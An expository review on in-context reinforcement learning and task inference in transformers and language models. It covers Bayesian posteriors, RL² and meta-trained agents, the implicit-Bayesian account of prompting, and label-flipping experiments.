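# In-context reinforcement learning in transformers and task inference in language models

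## Inferring the task and acting on it: the basic ideas

In-context reinforcement learning is the ability of a trained neural network to get better at a new task using the rewards it has received, while its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed. The network takes in a record of what has happened so far, and its actions change as the record grows. One explanation is that it infers which task it is in and then does what would be best in that task. Language models do something that looks similar when the same fixed network writes a legal brief or a pirate's monologue depending on the preceding text.

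How far does the resemblance go? Does the task that a large sequence model infers determine which goals, values or *persona* (a character, with traits and aims, that a language model can simulate) drive its behaviour, so that those of other tasks stay inactive? We call this selection *gating*. To make the question precise, we need some reinforcement learning, some probability and one formula.

### Reward, policy and episode

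Reinforcement learning is learning what to do from a numerical reward. As Sutton and Barto (2018) explain in their textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, the learner is not given the right answer for every example, as it would be in supervised learning. It has to try actions and see what reward follows, which may take many steps. It also has to divide its time between actions that have led to high rewards before (exploitation) and actions it knows too little about (exploration).

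The learner is the *agent*, and everything outside it is the *environment*. At each step the agent observes a state s, takes an action a and receives a reward r, which is a single number. A *policy*, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. An *episode* is one run from a start to an end, such as one game of chess, after which the environment resets. The agent aims to collect as much reward as possible over an episode. Sutton and Barto place the computation of reward outside the agent because the reward defines the task, and the agent must not be able to change it at will.

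The simplest problem of this kind is a *bandit*, named after the slot machine. The agent faces several levers with unknown average payouts, and pulling one does not change the situation for the next pull. A *Markov decision process* (MDP) adds states. An action affects both the reward and the next state, and the probabilities of both depend only on the current state and action. The state must therefore contain everything about the past that matters for the future, a requirement that fails when the task is hidden.

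### A task the agent cannot see

Suppose a robot stands in the middle of a room. The goal is on the left in task A and on the right in task B. Visiting the goal's side gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, and visiting the other side gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.1. After each visit, the robot returns to the middle. The room looks the same in both tasks.

If someone tells the robot which task it is in, it has nothing left to learn. Otherwise, it faces a *partially observed* problem, in which the full state includes more than it can observe. In *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023) define the full state as the task's identity together with the visible state. The agent observes the visible state, its previous action and the reward that followed. Most treatments of partial observability leave the reward out of the observation, but it has to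 be included here because only rewards distinguish A from B, and a policy that saw only the room could do no better than guess.

So the agent needs a memory that outlasts the episode. Its record of observations, actions and rewards is its *context*, written D below. *Meta-reinforcement learning* trains an agent on many tasks so that it learns how to adapt to a new one. Beck and colleagues illustrate it with goals placed on a circle around the agent's starting point. After training on many such goals, an agent can find a new one within a handful of episodes, while a standard algorithm starting from scratch may need hundreds of thousands of interactions.

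*Meta Reinforcement Learning As Task Inference* (Humplik, Galashov and colleagues, 2019) treats the task as the only unobserved quantity, drawn at the start and then constant. To act optimally, an agent then needs only the current state and the probability of each task given the record so far. In the room, the agent can therefore reduce a history of any length to a single number, the probability of A.

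### Bayes' rule in the room

Before any visit, let A and B be equally likely. These starting probabilities, 0.5 and 0.5, are the *prior*. The *likelihood* is the probability of the evidence if a given task is the true one: a reward on the left has likelihood 0.9 under A and 0.1 under B. The *posterior* is the probability of each task once the evidence has counted. Bayes' rule, with τ standing for a task, connects them:

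$$p(\tau \mid D) = \frac{p(\tau)\,p(D \mid \tau)}{\sum_{\tau'} p(\tau')\,p(D \mid \tau')}$$

The robot goes left and gets a reward. The posterior probability of A is now 0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9. If the robot goes left again and gets a second reward, the likelihood of both rewards is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 under A and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 under B, so the posterior of A rises to 0.81/0.82, or about 0.988. If the second visit brings no reward, the likelihoods are equal, 0.9 × 0.1 under A and 0.1 × 0.9 under B, so the posterior falls back to 0.5.

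The preferred action is the one with the higher expected reward, which is the average of its expected rewards under the two tasks, weighted by the tasks' posterior probabilities. After one reward, going left has an expected reward of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

| Evidence, all from visits to the left | Posterior of A | Expected reward, left | Expected reward, right | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
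| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Either |
| One reward | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.18 | Left |
| Two rewards | 0.988 | 0.89 | 0.11 | Left |
| One reward, one miss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Either |

The robot's own movements do not enter this calculation. Going left is not evidence that the goal is on the left, because the robot chose its direction without knowing the task. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) treats past actions as interventions and only the observations that follow them as evidence. This distinction is easy to miss when a model is trained on records of experts, because an expert knows where the goal is, so an expert's step to the left is evidence. If the robot treated its own first step to the left as an expert's, it would put all its probability on A before receiving any reward.

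### Learning in the context and learning in the weights

A *transformer* is a neural network that takes a sequence of items and predicts the next one. In the version discussed here, each prediction depends only on earlier items. When the items are pieces of text, the network is a language model. The items can also be records of observations, actions and rewards, and the network can then serve as a policy by predicting the next action.

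Such a network can learn in two ways. *In-weights learning* is the slow change that training makes to the weights, and *in-context learning* is a change in behaviour that comes from the context alone. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) measured the two separately in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. They trained transformers on sequences of eight labelled images of handwritten characters followed by a ninth image to label. To test in-context learning, they used two characters that had not appeared in training and assigned them the labels 0 and 1 at random in each sequence, so the network could get the answer only from the context. To test in-weights learning, they used characters from training with their usual labels and left the queried character out of the context. When all characters were equally common in training, the networks tended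 to gain one ability at the expense of the other. A single network developed both abilities when a few characters were very common and most were rare, roughly as words are in natural language.

Slow learning through weight updates can produce a network that adapts quickly to new tasks. Suppose that training draws a task at random and shows the network some experience from it, without ever revealing which task it was. Ortega and colleagues show that the predictor with the lowest average error weights every task by its posterior probability. Training for low error therefore pushes the network towards behaving as if it applied Bayes' rule, although nobody programmed the rule in and no weights change when it meets a new task. Their argument assumes that training finds the best predictor, which they call a very strong assumption.

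Definitions of in-context learning vary in breadth. Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, identify in-context reinforcement learning by performance that improves as task-related context accumulates. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, allow almost anything into the context, including demonstrations, summaries and feedback in words, but the context must carry evidence that can improve later decisions, so merely conditioning on a prompt does not count. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, use a much broader definition that covers every case where earlier context makes later predictions better, including remembering a cue, following an instruction or playing a role. In one of their examples, a prompt that presented the answer as the work of a masterful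 French translator did better than a simple prompt with a few sample translations.

A role prompt meets the wide definition but may well not meet the narrow one, since it need not involve any trial, reward or improvement. The comparison between agents and personas is based on what both definitions include, a fixed network whose behaviour depends on something it has inferred from context.

### Gating as a formula

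Write $\pi^*_\tau(a \mid s)$ for the policy that is best in task τ. An agent gates its behaviour by the inferred task if its own policy is the average of these policies, each weighted by the posterior of its task:

$$\pi(a \mid s, D) = \sum_\tau p(\tau \mid D)\,\pi^*_\tau(a \mid s)$$

In the room, the best policy in task A always goes left and the best policy in task B always goes right. After one reward on the left, the formula therefore gives left a probability of 0.9 and right a probability of 0.1. After two, the probability of right falls to about 0.012. The robot can still pursue the goal of task B, but that goal now has almost no influence. Two misses on the left would restore even odds.

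The formula is close to one that Ortega and colleagues give for agents trained on expert actions. It describes the behaviour of an agent that draws one task from the posterior and acts optimally for that task (*posterior sampling*). *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) states a more general version for transformers, in which the policy for each task need not be optimal. This version defines only behaviour, so a network can satisfy it without holding an explicit probability for any task. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses "gating" in a different sense, to mean a mechanism that chooses between an in-weights and an in-context predictor.

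A good agent can depart from the formula. After one reward, a robot that wants the highest expected reward on its next visit always goes left, whereas the formula would have it go left nine times in ten. An agent may also depart from the formula to gain information. Suppose a button in the middle of the room gives a reward of 0.4 and lights up a sign naming the task. With three moves left and no evidence yet, pressing it first has an expected total reward of 0.4 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.2, compared with 0.5 + 0.82 + 0.82 = 2.14 for the best plan without it. A *Bayes-optimal* agent, which maximises expected reward over the posterior and counts the value of information, presses the button. An agent that follows the formula never does, because pressing is not the best move in either A or B. Despite these exceptions, a task with a low posterior should still have little influence on what the agent does,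 and this is the principle that matters for gating.

The same formula can be applied to a language model, with the hidden τ as the kind of text or the character behind it, D as the prompt and conversation, and the action as the next piece of text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes models that learn to simulate many characters in pretraining, after which further training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. Whether the weights a model gives these characters behave like posterior probabilities is an empirical question.

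### Four ways gating can fail

The formula has few parts, and each can go wrong.

**The true task is missing.** Ortega and colleagues assume that the true task is among those the system considers, which they call the realizable case. If the goal is instead behind the robot, left and right are each rewarded only one time in ten. A miss on the left raises the posterior of B to 0.9, a miss on the right brings it back to 0.5, and this can continue indefinitely. The probabilities of A and B always add up to one, so no evidence can give any probability to a task that is not on the list. Moeini and colleagues report a similar hypothesis about early meta-trained agents, which did well only on tasks similar to their training tasks. Under this hypothesis, the network finds the most similar training tasks and acts as if it were in one of them.

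**The prior is wrong.** A network's prior comes from its training. If B was 99 times as common as A in training, the robot starts with a probability of 0.01 for A. Two rewards on the left, which were nearly conclusive before, now raise the probability of A only to 0.45, so the robot still prefers the right. A third reward raises it to 0.88. More evidence corrects a bad prior, provided that the true task started with a probability above zero and the agent survives its early mistakes.

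**The agent misreads the evidence.** One reward and one miss on the left should leave the robot undecided, whichever came first. A robot that looked only at its latest visit would assign A a probability of 0.9 in one order and 0.1 in the other. Chen and colleagues found a similar fault in transformers trained on bandits, whose action probabilities shifted when the researchers rearranged the context without changing the information in it. This happened even in models that earned nearly as much reward as a true posterior sampler, so a high reward is weak evidence of sound inference. Run and Ding point out that earlier context can also become outdated when the environment changes. If the goal moves to the right after ten rewards on the left, a robot that assumes the task never changes needs ten misses on the left to get back to even odds.

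**An unlikely task still affects the action.** The robot's inference is sound, but its behaviour does not follow from it. After two rewards on the left, the posterior of B is 0.012, yet the robot goes right one time in five. We call it *leakage* when the values of a task affect the agent's actions even though the agent's own estimate gives that task a very low probability.

Leakage is hard to tell from the other failures by behaviour alone. A robot that goes right one time in five could also be following the formula with a posterior of 0.2 for B, because of a bad prior or misread evidence. Telling the two apart requires a second measurement of the posterior. If the network also predicts rewards, a robot with the correct posterior predicts 0.89 from a visit to the left, while one that gives B a probability of 0.2 predicts 0.74. The same ambiguity arises when a language model produces a hostile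 character in an ordinary conversation. The model may have mistaken the conversation for one in which such a character belongs, or it may have identified the conversation correctly and produced the character anyway. Better cues in the context could correct the mistaken identification, but they would do little if the identification was already correct.

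## 2016–2020: recurrent agents that learn to learn

In November 2016, two groups published the kind of agent that the robot in the room would need. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) and *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) both used a *recurrent network*, which reads one step at a time and carries a list of numbers, its *memory state*, from each step to the next. Ordinary reinforcement learning set the network's weights over many tasks. The weights were then fixed, so the agent had to store anything it learned about a new task in its memory state.

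### Why reward pushes the task into memory

RL² draws a task at random, lets the agent play several episodes of it (together, a *trial*), and then draws another task. At every step the network receives the current state, its last action, the reward that followed and a flag that marks the end of an episode. The memory state carries over from one episode to the next, but RL² resets it at the end of the trial. Training maximises the total reward of the trial, so a poor first episode can be worthwhile if the agent learns something that raises its reward in later ones. Wang and colleagues used almost the same design, with one long episode per task.

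In the room, a network that ignores its rewards earns an average of 0.5 per visit. A network that uses the first reward to choose its second move earns an average of 0.82 on the second visit. To do this, its memory must be in a different state after a reward than after a miss. Training therefore favours weights that store the reward in memory and use it to choose the next move.

On the fourth visit, a robot that follows the majority of its first three results earns 0.88 on average, while one that follows only the latest result still earns 0.82. Training for reward therefore favours a memory state that tallies the evidence for each side, and this tally determines the posterior probability of A.

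Duan and colleagues add that this argument holds only if different tasks require different strategies. If the same behaviour is best in two tasks, the network gains no reward by telling them apart. Wang and colleagues tested whether the reward input was essential by removing it and keeping the other inputs. Performance fell to chance on all their bandit tasks.

### What the agents could do

Duan and colleagues compared RL² with human-designed algorithms for bandits and for small, randomly generated MDPs. The table gives average total rewards. Posterior sampling here had access to the true distribution of tasks.

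| Problem | Random actions | Posterior sampling | Best designed algorithm | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit, 5 arms, 10 pulls | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Bandit, 50 arms, 100 pulls | 49.8 | 64.5 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| Bandit, 50 arms, 500 pulls | 249.6 | 427.2 | 463.7 | 438.9 |
| Random MDP, 10 episodes | 100.1 | 138.1 | 150.2 | 156.2 |
| Random MDP, 100 episodes | 999.4 | 1939.5 | 1973.9 | 1913.7 |

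RL² did best on short trials and fell behind on long ones. To find out why, Duan and colleagues trained the same network to imitate the *Gittins index*, which is Bayes-optimal for discounted bandits with no time limit and was the strongest designed algorithm on the 50-arm bandits. The network then matched its performance, so it could represent a better strategy than the one it had learned through reinforcement learning.

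RL² also trained an agent to find a target in a maze using only images. Its successful runs averaged 52.4 steps in the first episode and 39.1 in the second, when it could remember where the target was. Occasionally it forgot and searched again. RL² later served as a baseline for the 2022 work on algorithm distillation.

Wang and colleagues were more interested in tasks whose structure an agent could exploit. One was a bandit with eleven arms and five pulls. One of the first ten arms paid 5 and the other nine paid 1. The eleventh paid at most 1, but the size of its payout identified the arm that paid 5. The eleventh arm pays 0.55 on average, while a random choice among the others pays 1.4. Over five pulls, however, starting with the eleventh arm gives an expected total of 0.55 + 4 × 5 = 20.55, while trying the other arms one by one gives 11. The trained agent pulled the eleventh arm once and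 then pulled the arm that paid 5 every time. Posterior sampling searched through the first ten arms instead, for the same reason that the robot following the gating formula never presses the button.

### From low average loss to Bayes' rule

Ortega and colleagues gave a theory of such agents in 2019. It starts with prediction, where there are no actions. Draw a task τ, let it generate a sequence D, and charge the network −log q(D), where q(D) is the probability that the network gave to that sequence. The average loss is

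$$-\sum_\tau p(\tau)\sum_D p(D\mid\tau)\log q(D) \;=\; -\sum_D p(D)\log q(D), \qquad p(D)=\sum_\tau p(\tau)\,p(D\mid\tau)$$

The task drops out on the right because the loss depends only on the sequence. A standard result of information theory is that this quantity is smallest when q equals p, the mixture of all tasks weighted by their prior probabilities. To get the prediction for the next item x, divide the probability of the sequence with x added by the probability of the sequence so far:

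$$p(x\mid D)=\sum_\tau p(\tau\mid D)\,p(x\mid\tau,D)$$

The weights are now posterior probabilities.

Coin flips show where the rule comes from. Suppose that each training sequence comes from a new coin, whose probability of heads θ is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. Half of all sequences then begin with heads, and 1/3, the average of θ², begin with two heads. So (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3 of the sequences that begin with heads continue with heads. A network that predicts 2/3 at this point has an average loss of 0.637, the lowest possible, compared with 0.693 for a prediction of 1/2. Coins that favour heads are overrepresented among the sequences that begin with heads, so the training data already include the Bayesian weighting.

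The same division works for any record. The share of sequences that begin with one particular order of h heads and t tails is

$$\int_0^1 \theta^h(1-\theta)^t\,d\theta=\frac{h!\,t!}{(h+t+1)!}$$

Dividing the value for h + 1 heads by the value for h heads gives the best prediction:

$$p(\text{heads}\mid D)=\frac{h+1}{h+t+2}=\frac{\text{heads}+1}{\text{flips}+2}$$

After two heads and a tail, in any order, the probability that the next flip is heads is 3/5. An ideal predictor therefore needs only one memory state for each pair of counts, and these states form a grid. Ortega and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on sequences of ten flips, and its memory states formed a similar grid when plotted.

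Two extensions move the argument from predictions to actions. In the first, the network predicts what an expert who knows the task would do. During training the agent chooses its own actions and the expert only provides the target for the loss, so the record contains nothing the agent could not have known. The best policy is then the gating formula, which is posterior sampling. However, this requires already knowing the best policy for every training task.

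The second extension uses rewards and needs no experts. For each action, the network estimates the sum of all future rewards, averaged over the tasks that are still possible given the record. Those rewards depend on what the agent will have learned by then, so the estimate includes the value of information. An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate is therefore Bayes-optimal. RL² has the same goal but adjusts its policy directly. An agent trained perfectly on expert actions would thus follow the gating formula, while one trained perfectly on reward would depart from it whenever gathering information would raise later rewards by more than it lowers immediate ones.

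### Comparing the network's memory with a Bayesian agent's

All this assumes that training finds the best possible network. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption on 14 tasks with known optimal solutions. Ten were prediction tasks: three with coins, three with three-sided dice, and four with numbers drawn from exponential or normal distributions. The other four were two-armed bandits. Every episode lasted 20 steps. For each task, they trained ten networks and compared them with the Bayes-optimal agent over 500 episodes.

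They first compared the trained networks' behaviour with that of the optimal agents. On the prediction tasks, they measured how far the network's probabilities were from the optimal ones at each step. On the bandits, they compared rewards, because several policies can be optimal. The trained networks were almost indistinguishable from the optimal agents on both measures. Networks with different starting weights behaved differently early in training but converged on the same optimal behaviour.

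Two agents can behave alike but work differently inside, so Mikulik and colleagues also compared the agents' internal states. The Bayes-optimal coin predictor's state is simply its counts of heads and tails. One agent can *simulate* another if the other's states can be translated into its own so that matching states give the same output and still match after both agents receive the same new input.

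Mikulik and colleagues trained a second network to do the translating and tested it on 500 new episodes in which both agents received the same inputs. Because the memory states were large (64 numbers for prediction and 512 for bandits), the researchers kept only the two to four directions in which the memory varied most, matching the count of numbers in the optimal agent's state. These directions captured 88 to 97 per cent of the variation.

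Translation from the network to the Bayes-optimal agent worked well, with small errors in both states and outputs, but translation in the opposite direction often produced noticeably different outputs. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks retain more information than they need. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts, so the Bayesian agent is in the same state after either. If the network is in a different state after each, the Bayesian state does not contain enough information to determine which one. The training loss does not penalise the network for keeping this extra information.

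The match between states is weaker evidence than it looks, because on the bandits even untrained networks often matched the optimal agent's states about as well as trained ones did. A large recurrent network with random weights tends to reach a different state after every history, and a translator can recover the counts from that state. The evidence for Bayesian computation therefore comes mostly from the outputs.

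Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, repeated the simulation test on six classes of task, including some where the hidden state changes over time. RL² agents could act almost optimally even when their memory states matched the Bayesian ones poorly. The match improved when a separate part of the network learned to predict the next observation and reward, and the policy used its output. In a version of the eleven-arm bandit, only the agents with this predictive part learned the optimal policy. Wang and colleagues' agent had learned without one, but it had a separate input for each possible payout, which Kuo and colleagues' agents lacked. Whether reward alone teaches an agent to give up immediate reward for information may therefore depend on details as small as how payouts are encoded.

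### Outside the training tasks

A Bayes-optimal agent is optimal only for the tasks it was trained on. Suppose the ideal coin predictor sees a sequence that strictly alternates between heads and tails. After eight flips, it predicts heads with probability 5/10. Although its inference is sound, it will never do much better than chance, because no coin in its training alternated.

Wang and colleagues trained agents on one type of two-armed bandit and tested them on another. In some bandits, the payout probabilities of the two arms always added up to one, so a miss on one arm gave the same information as a win on the other. Agents trained on these did worse on bandits with independent arms, and agents trained on independent arms failed to exploit the link when there was one. Bayesian agents with the wrong prior would behave the same way.

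Other results from the same experiment are harder to explain this way. Agents trained on linked arms with reward probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 also did well at 0.6 and 0.4. This is expected, since the best rule in both cases is to count a miss on one arm as a win for the other and pull whichever arm is ahead. But training at 0.6 and 0.4 carried over relatively poorly to easier bandits, even though the same rule is best there. Those agents had probably not fully learned the rule, because rewards are a much noisier guide when the arms are so similar.

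The theory determines what the best network does only for records that can occur in training. Ortega and colleagues point out that for other records, including longer ones, the network's behaviour depends entirely on how it happens to generalise. The networks of Mikulik and colleagues maintained their performance when episodes grew from 20 steps to 30, but that is a small extension of a familiar task.

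### Why training on reward can produce a learning algorithm

The Bayesian argument describes the best behaviour and leaves open which computation in the network produces it. Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025), in *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, worked this out for a transformer with a simplified form of attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different positions. The network does not choose actions. It estimates the *value* of a state, v(s), which is the expected sum of future rewards under a fixed policy, with rewards k steps away multiplied by γᵏ for some γ below 1. A standard way to learn values is *temporal-difference learning* (TD), which corrects the estimate after each move from s to s′ with reward r:

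$$v(s)\leftarrow v(s)+\alpha\,[\,r+\gamma v(s')-v(s)\,]$$

The step size α controls how far the old estimate moves towards the new one, r + γv(s′). Earlier work had found weights that make each layer of the transformer apply one round of these corrections to the data in its context. Wang, Chandra and Zhang proved that, with these weights, the output approaches the true value as the number of layers grows. They also proved that, in the limit of many layers, the weights are a global minimum of the pretraining loss, which measures the size of the average update that training would make.

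In their experiments, a 30-layer network trained on 20,000 random tasks arrived at these weights whether they trained it with TD or with the Monte Carlo method, which compares each estimate with the rewards that actually followed. The Monte Carlo result is more telling because a network trained that way cannot have got TD by copying its training algorithm. The proof is weaker than the experiments because it shows that the weights are one of the best solutions, but not that training must reach them.

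In *Beyond Linear Attention*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026) extended the result to softmax attention, which practical transformers use. Their proof requires most of each state's attention to go to records of that same state (more than 95 per cent when γ is 0.9). *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* (2026) gives a similar result for a transformer that performs its updates one after another as it generates output, instead of layer by layer.

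These proofs cover value estimation, and Xie and colleagues leave action selection to future work. They also barely address inference from scarce evidence. In the proof by Wang, Chandra and Zhang, the context lists every state with its reward and exact transition probabilities, and Xie and colleagues let the context grow without limit. In both settings the context determines the task, so a prior over tasks makes no difference. A network that runs TD in its layers can adapt to a new task without comparing it with a list of known ones, so adaptation in context does not by itself prove task inference.

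## 2021–2023: language-model prompting explained as inference about a hidden concept

RL² could adapt to a new task because its designers had trained it on many tasks. OpenAI trained its 2020 language model, GPT-3, only to predict the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in ordinary text, yet GPT-3 can also adapt to a task given in its prompt. For example, given the prompt "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was", it gives the highest probability to "Polish". Xie, Liang and colleagues argued in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) that ordinary text already amounts to a training set of many hidden tasks.

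### Documents with a hidden concept

A short biography tends to move from name to nationality to occupation, whoever it is about. Xie and colleagues call the hidden property that sets such a pattern the document's *concept*. It corresponds to the task τ. The text never names it, but a network that infers it can predict the next token better. By the argument of Ortega and colleagues, the network with the lowest loss weights each concept by its posterior probability, and its answer to a prompt is then

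$$p(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt})=\int p(\text{output}\mid\text{concept},\text{prompt})\;p(\text{concept}\mid\text{prompt})\;d(\text{concept})$$

This is the earlier prediction formula with an integral instead of a sum, because concepts may form a continuous range. If only one concept has a substantial posterior probability given the examples, the model answers according to that concept.

To prove when this happens, Xie and colleagues modelled text with a *hidden Markov model*, in which an unseen state changes at each step and emits a token. The probability of each change depends only on the current state and the concept θ. A document comes from drawing one θ from the prior and running the model. A prompt consists of n examples that share a concept θ*. Each example has k tokens, the last of which is the answer, and a separator such as a line break follows each example.

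Such a prompt looks unlike any document. In a biography, "German" may lead to "physicist" but hardly ever to "Mahatma Gandhi". Every break between examples is therefore an improbable event that could mislead the model about the concept. Xie and colleagues proved that the right concept still wins if, for every rival θ,

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^*\,\|\,\theta)\;>\;\epsilon_{\text{start}}+\epsilon_{\text{delim}}$$

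Here KLⱼ is the average amount, in log probability, by which the jth token of an example favours the correct concept θ* over a rival θ. The terms on the right limit how strongly the separator and the unnatural start of an example can favour the rival. Suppose a typical example favours the correct concept by a factor of 8, and together they favour the rival by a factor of 2 at most. Each example then typically multiplies the odds of the correct concept by at least 4, and five examples multiply them by about a thousand. If the separator and unnatural start could favour the rival by a factor of 10, the guarantee would no longer hold.

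Under this condition, the model's most probable answer becomes the correct one as the number of examples grows. The proof assumes that the model has learned the distribution of its training text perfectly and that θ* occurs in that text. If another concept is too similar to θ* to rule out, its predictions are similar too, so mistaking it for θ* reduces accuracy only a little.

Every token of an example, including those in the question, is evidence about the concept, so longer examples should help. Xie and colleagues tested this with GPT-3 on short passages from LAMBADA, a benchmark in which the model predicts a passage's last word. Accuracy was 69.8 per cent after five short examples and 70.7 per cent after five long ones. Repeating the short examples to make the prompt longer did not help (69.6 per cent). The results fit the theory, but a difference of 0.9 points is weak support for it.

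### The GINC experiments

Real training text is too messy to show which of its properties matter, so Xie and colleagues generated their own. Their dataset, GINC, has five equally common concepts, 1,000 documents and about 10 million tokens. Each hidden state combines an entity (such as Einstein) with a property (such as nationality), and a table of ten entities by ten properties determines which token appears. The tokens are meaningless strings of letters. The entity rarely changes from one step to the next, while the concept determines how the property changes.

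The researchers trained transformers and a recurrent network on this text and tested them on prompts with up to 64 examples. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after 64 examples of ten tokens each.

| Network | 50 different tokens | 100 different tokens | 150 different tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 60.2 | 67.4 | 92.8 |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 81.2 | 84.6 | 98.4 |
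| Transformer, 16 layers | 84.7 | 88.7 | 98.1 |
| Recurrent network | 95.8 | 95.8 | 99.2 |

A larger vocabulary makes the task easier because each token reveals more about the hidden state. Accuracy also rose with the number and length of the examples, as the theory predicts.

The hidden concepts were essential to in-context learning. A four-layer transformer trained on a single concept did not improve with examples in its prompt. In-context learning also failed after training on random text, although that text contained every possible pair of neighbouring tokens. A transformer trained on all five concepts failed when the prompts came from five new ones. This is the first failure of gating described earlier, in which the true task is missing from the list.

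The theory leaves some of the results unexplained. With 50 different tokens, the recurrent network predicted new documents slightly worse than the 16-layer transformer, with a loss of 1.35 against 1.33, yet it answered far more prompts correctly. Low loss on documents therefore does not guarantee good inference from prompts, which are unlike the documents. Rearranging the same four examples also changed a transformer's accuracy by 10 to 40 points. However, rearranging examples changes the breaks between them, so even exact inference might depend somewhat on order.

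### Abrupt switches between hypotheses

The GINC experiments tested small networks on artificial text. Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues looked for similar inference in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models in *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023), using only coin flips. They gave a model a sequence such as heads-tails-tails, repeated a varying number of times, and either let it continue the sequence or asked whether a random process had produced it.

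With few flips in the prompt, the continuations looked random. With more, one GPT-3.5 model switched sharply to repeating the pattern and gave almost all its probability to continuations that fitted it, although only 3 of the 64 possible six-flip continuations do. When asked to judge whether the sequence was random, GPT-3.5 answered with high confidence that it was until the prompt reached a certain length, and soon afterwards answered with high confidence that it was not. That length differed between patterns, but the switch appeared in all nine that the researchers tested. An older GPT-3.5 model changed more gradually on longer patterns and never reached the same level of confidence.

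Bigelow and colleagues take the abruptness as a sign that the model selects the single most probable hypothesis instead of averaging over all of them, as the integral does, but averaging can also produce an abrupt change. Suppose that a model gives a repeating pattern prior odds of 1 to 1,024 against a fair coin. Each flip that fits the pattern doubles those odds, because it has probability 1 under the pattern and 1/2 under the coin. The posterior probability of the pattern is 0.11 after seven such flips, 0.5 after ten, and 0.89 after thirteen. The gating formula therefore also predicts a long period with little visible change followed by a rapid switch, so the switch alone is not enough to distinguish selection from averaging.

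The hypotheses can differ from those a statistician would choose. GPT-3.5's "random" flips avoided long runs of heads or tails, as people's do when they try to be random. A simple rule that kept the average of the last five flips near its target matched GPT-3.5's flips better than a real coin did.

### Why wrong labels can do little harm

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, reported a result that seems to contradict the inference account. They gave six language models 16 labelled examples from tasks such as judging whether a review is positive, then replaced the labels with random ones. Across up to 26 datasets, performance fell by only 0 to 5 points, and examples with random labels still worked better than no examples. If the models had inferred the task from how inputs were paired with labels, random labels should have made their answers much worse.

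Other features of the examples mattered more. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated text usually lowered performance by 3 to 16 points. Using random English words as labels lowered it by 5 to 16 points in models that predicted labels from inputs in the usual way. Without the format of paired inputs and labels, the examples helped little or not at all. Min and colleagues concluded that the examples mostly help a model find a task it learned in pretraining.

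Bayesian inference can produce the same result. For example, a model might have to infer whether the task is ordinary sentiment labelling or sentiment labelling with the two labels swapped, where one label in ten is a mistake in either task. Each label that matches the true sentiment then favours the ordinary task by 9 to 1, and each label that doesn't match favours the swapped task by the same ratio. If eight of 16 random labels match, which is the average, the evidence cancels and the posterior equals the prior. Ordinary labelling is far more common in text, so the model continues to label correctly. It can still infer that the task is sentiment labelling from the inputs, the label words and the format.

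Random labels should still make a careful reasoner less confident, since they suggest that labels are unreliable. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, found this drop in confidence by measuring the probabilities that models gave to the correct labels. Random labels lowered these probabilities in almost every case where the model had been doing better than chance. The effect grew with the number of examples and the size of the model, but it was easy to miss when looking only at accuracy.

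### Flipped labels and new mappings

Swapping all the labels is a stricter test because the evidence no longer cancels out. In the calculation above, if a model's prior odds for the swapped task are 1 to 1,000, that task should become the more probable one after four examples, which multiply its odds by 9⁴, or 6,561.

Jerry Wei and colleagues ran this test with 16 examples per label in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023). They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the examples should score well below 50 per cent. Small models hardly changed their answers. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's larger models, fell from 90.3 to 22.5 per cent, so it mostly followed the swapped labels. GPT-3 models fell only to about chance. Instruction tuning, which trains a model further on tasks phrased as instructions, made it harder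 for the examples to override the labels' usual meanings. Google's PaLM fell as low as 31 per cent, while its instruction-tuned versions never dropped clearly below chance. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) confirmed the effect of size in other model families.

More recent small models also adapt only partly to swapped labels. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. On one set of film reviews, Llama 3.1 8B was 92.5 per cent accurate after eight correct examples and 47.4 per cent accurate after eight with swapped labels. It had stopped following the labels' usual meaning without adopting the new one. The paper's headline figure, a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, is uninformative because it counts only answers that match both the true label and the swapped one,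 which is impossible. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) also found that a model struggled with swapped labels in its prompt and did much better after its weights were updated.

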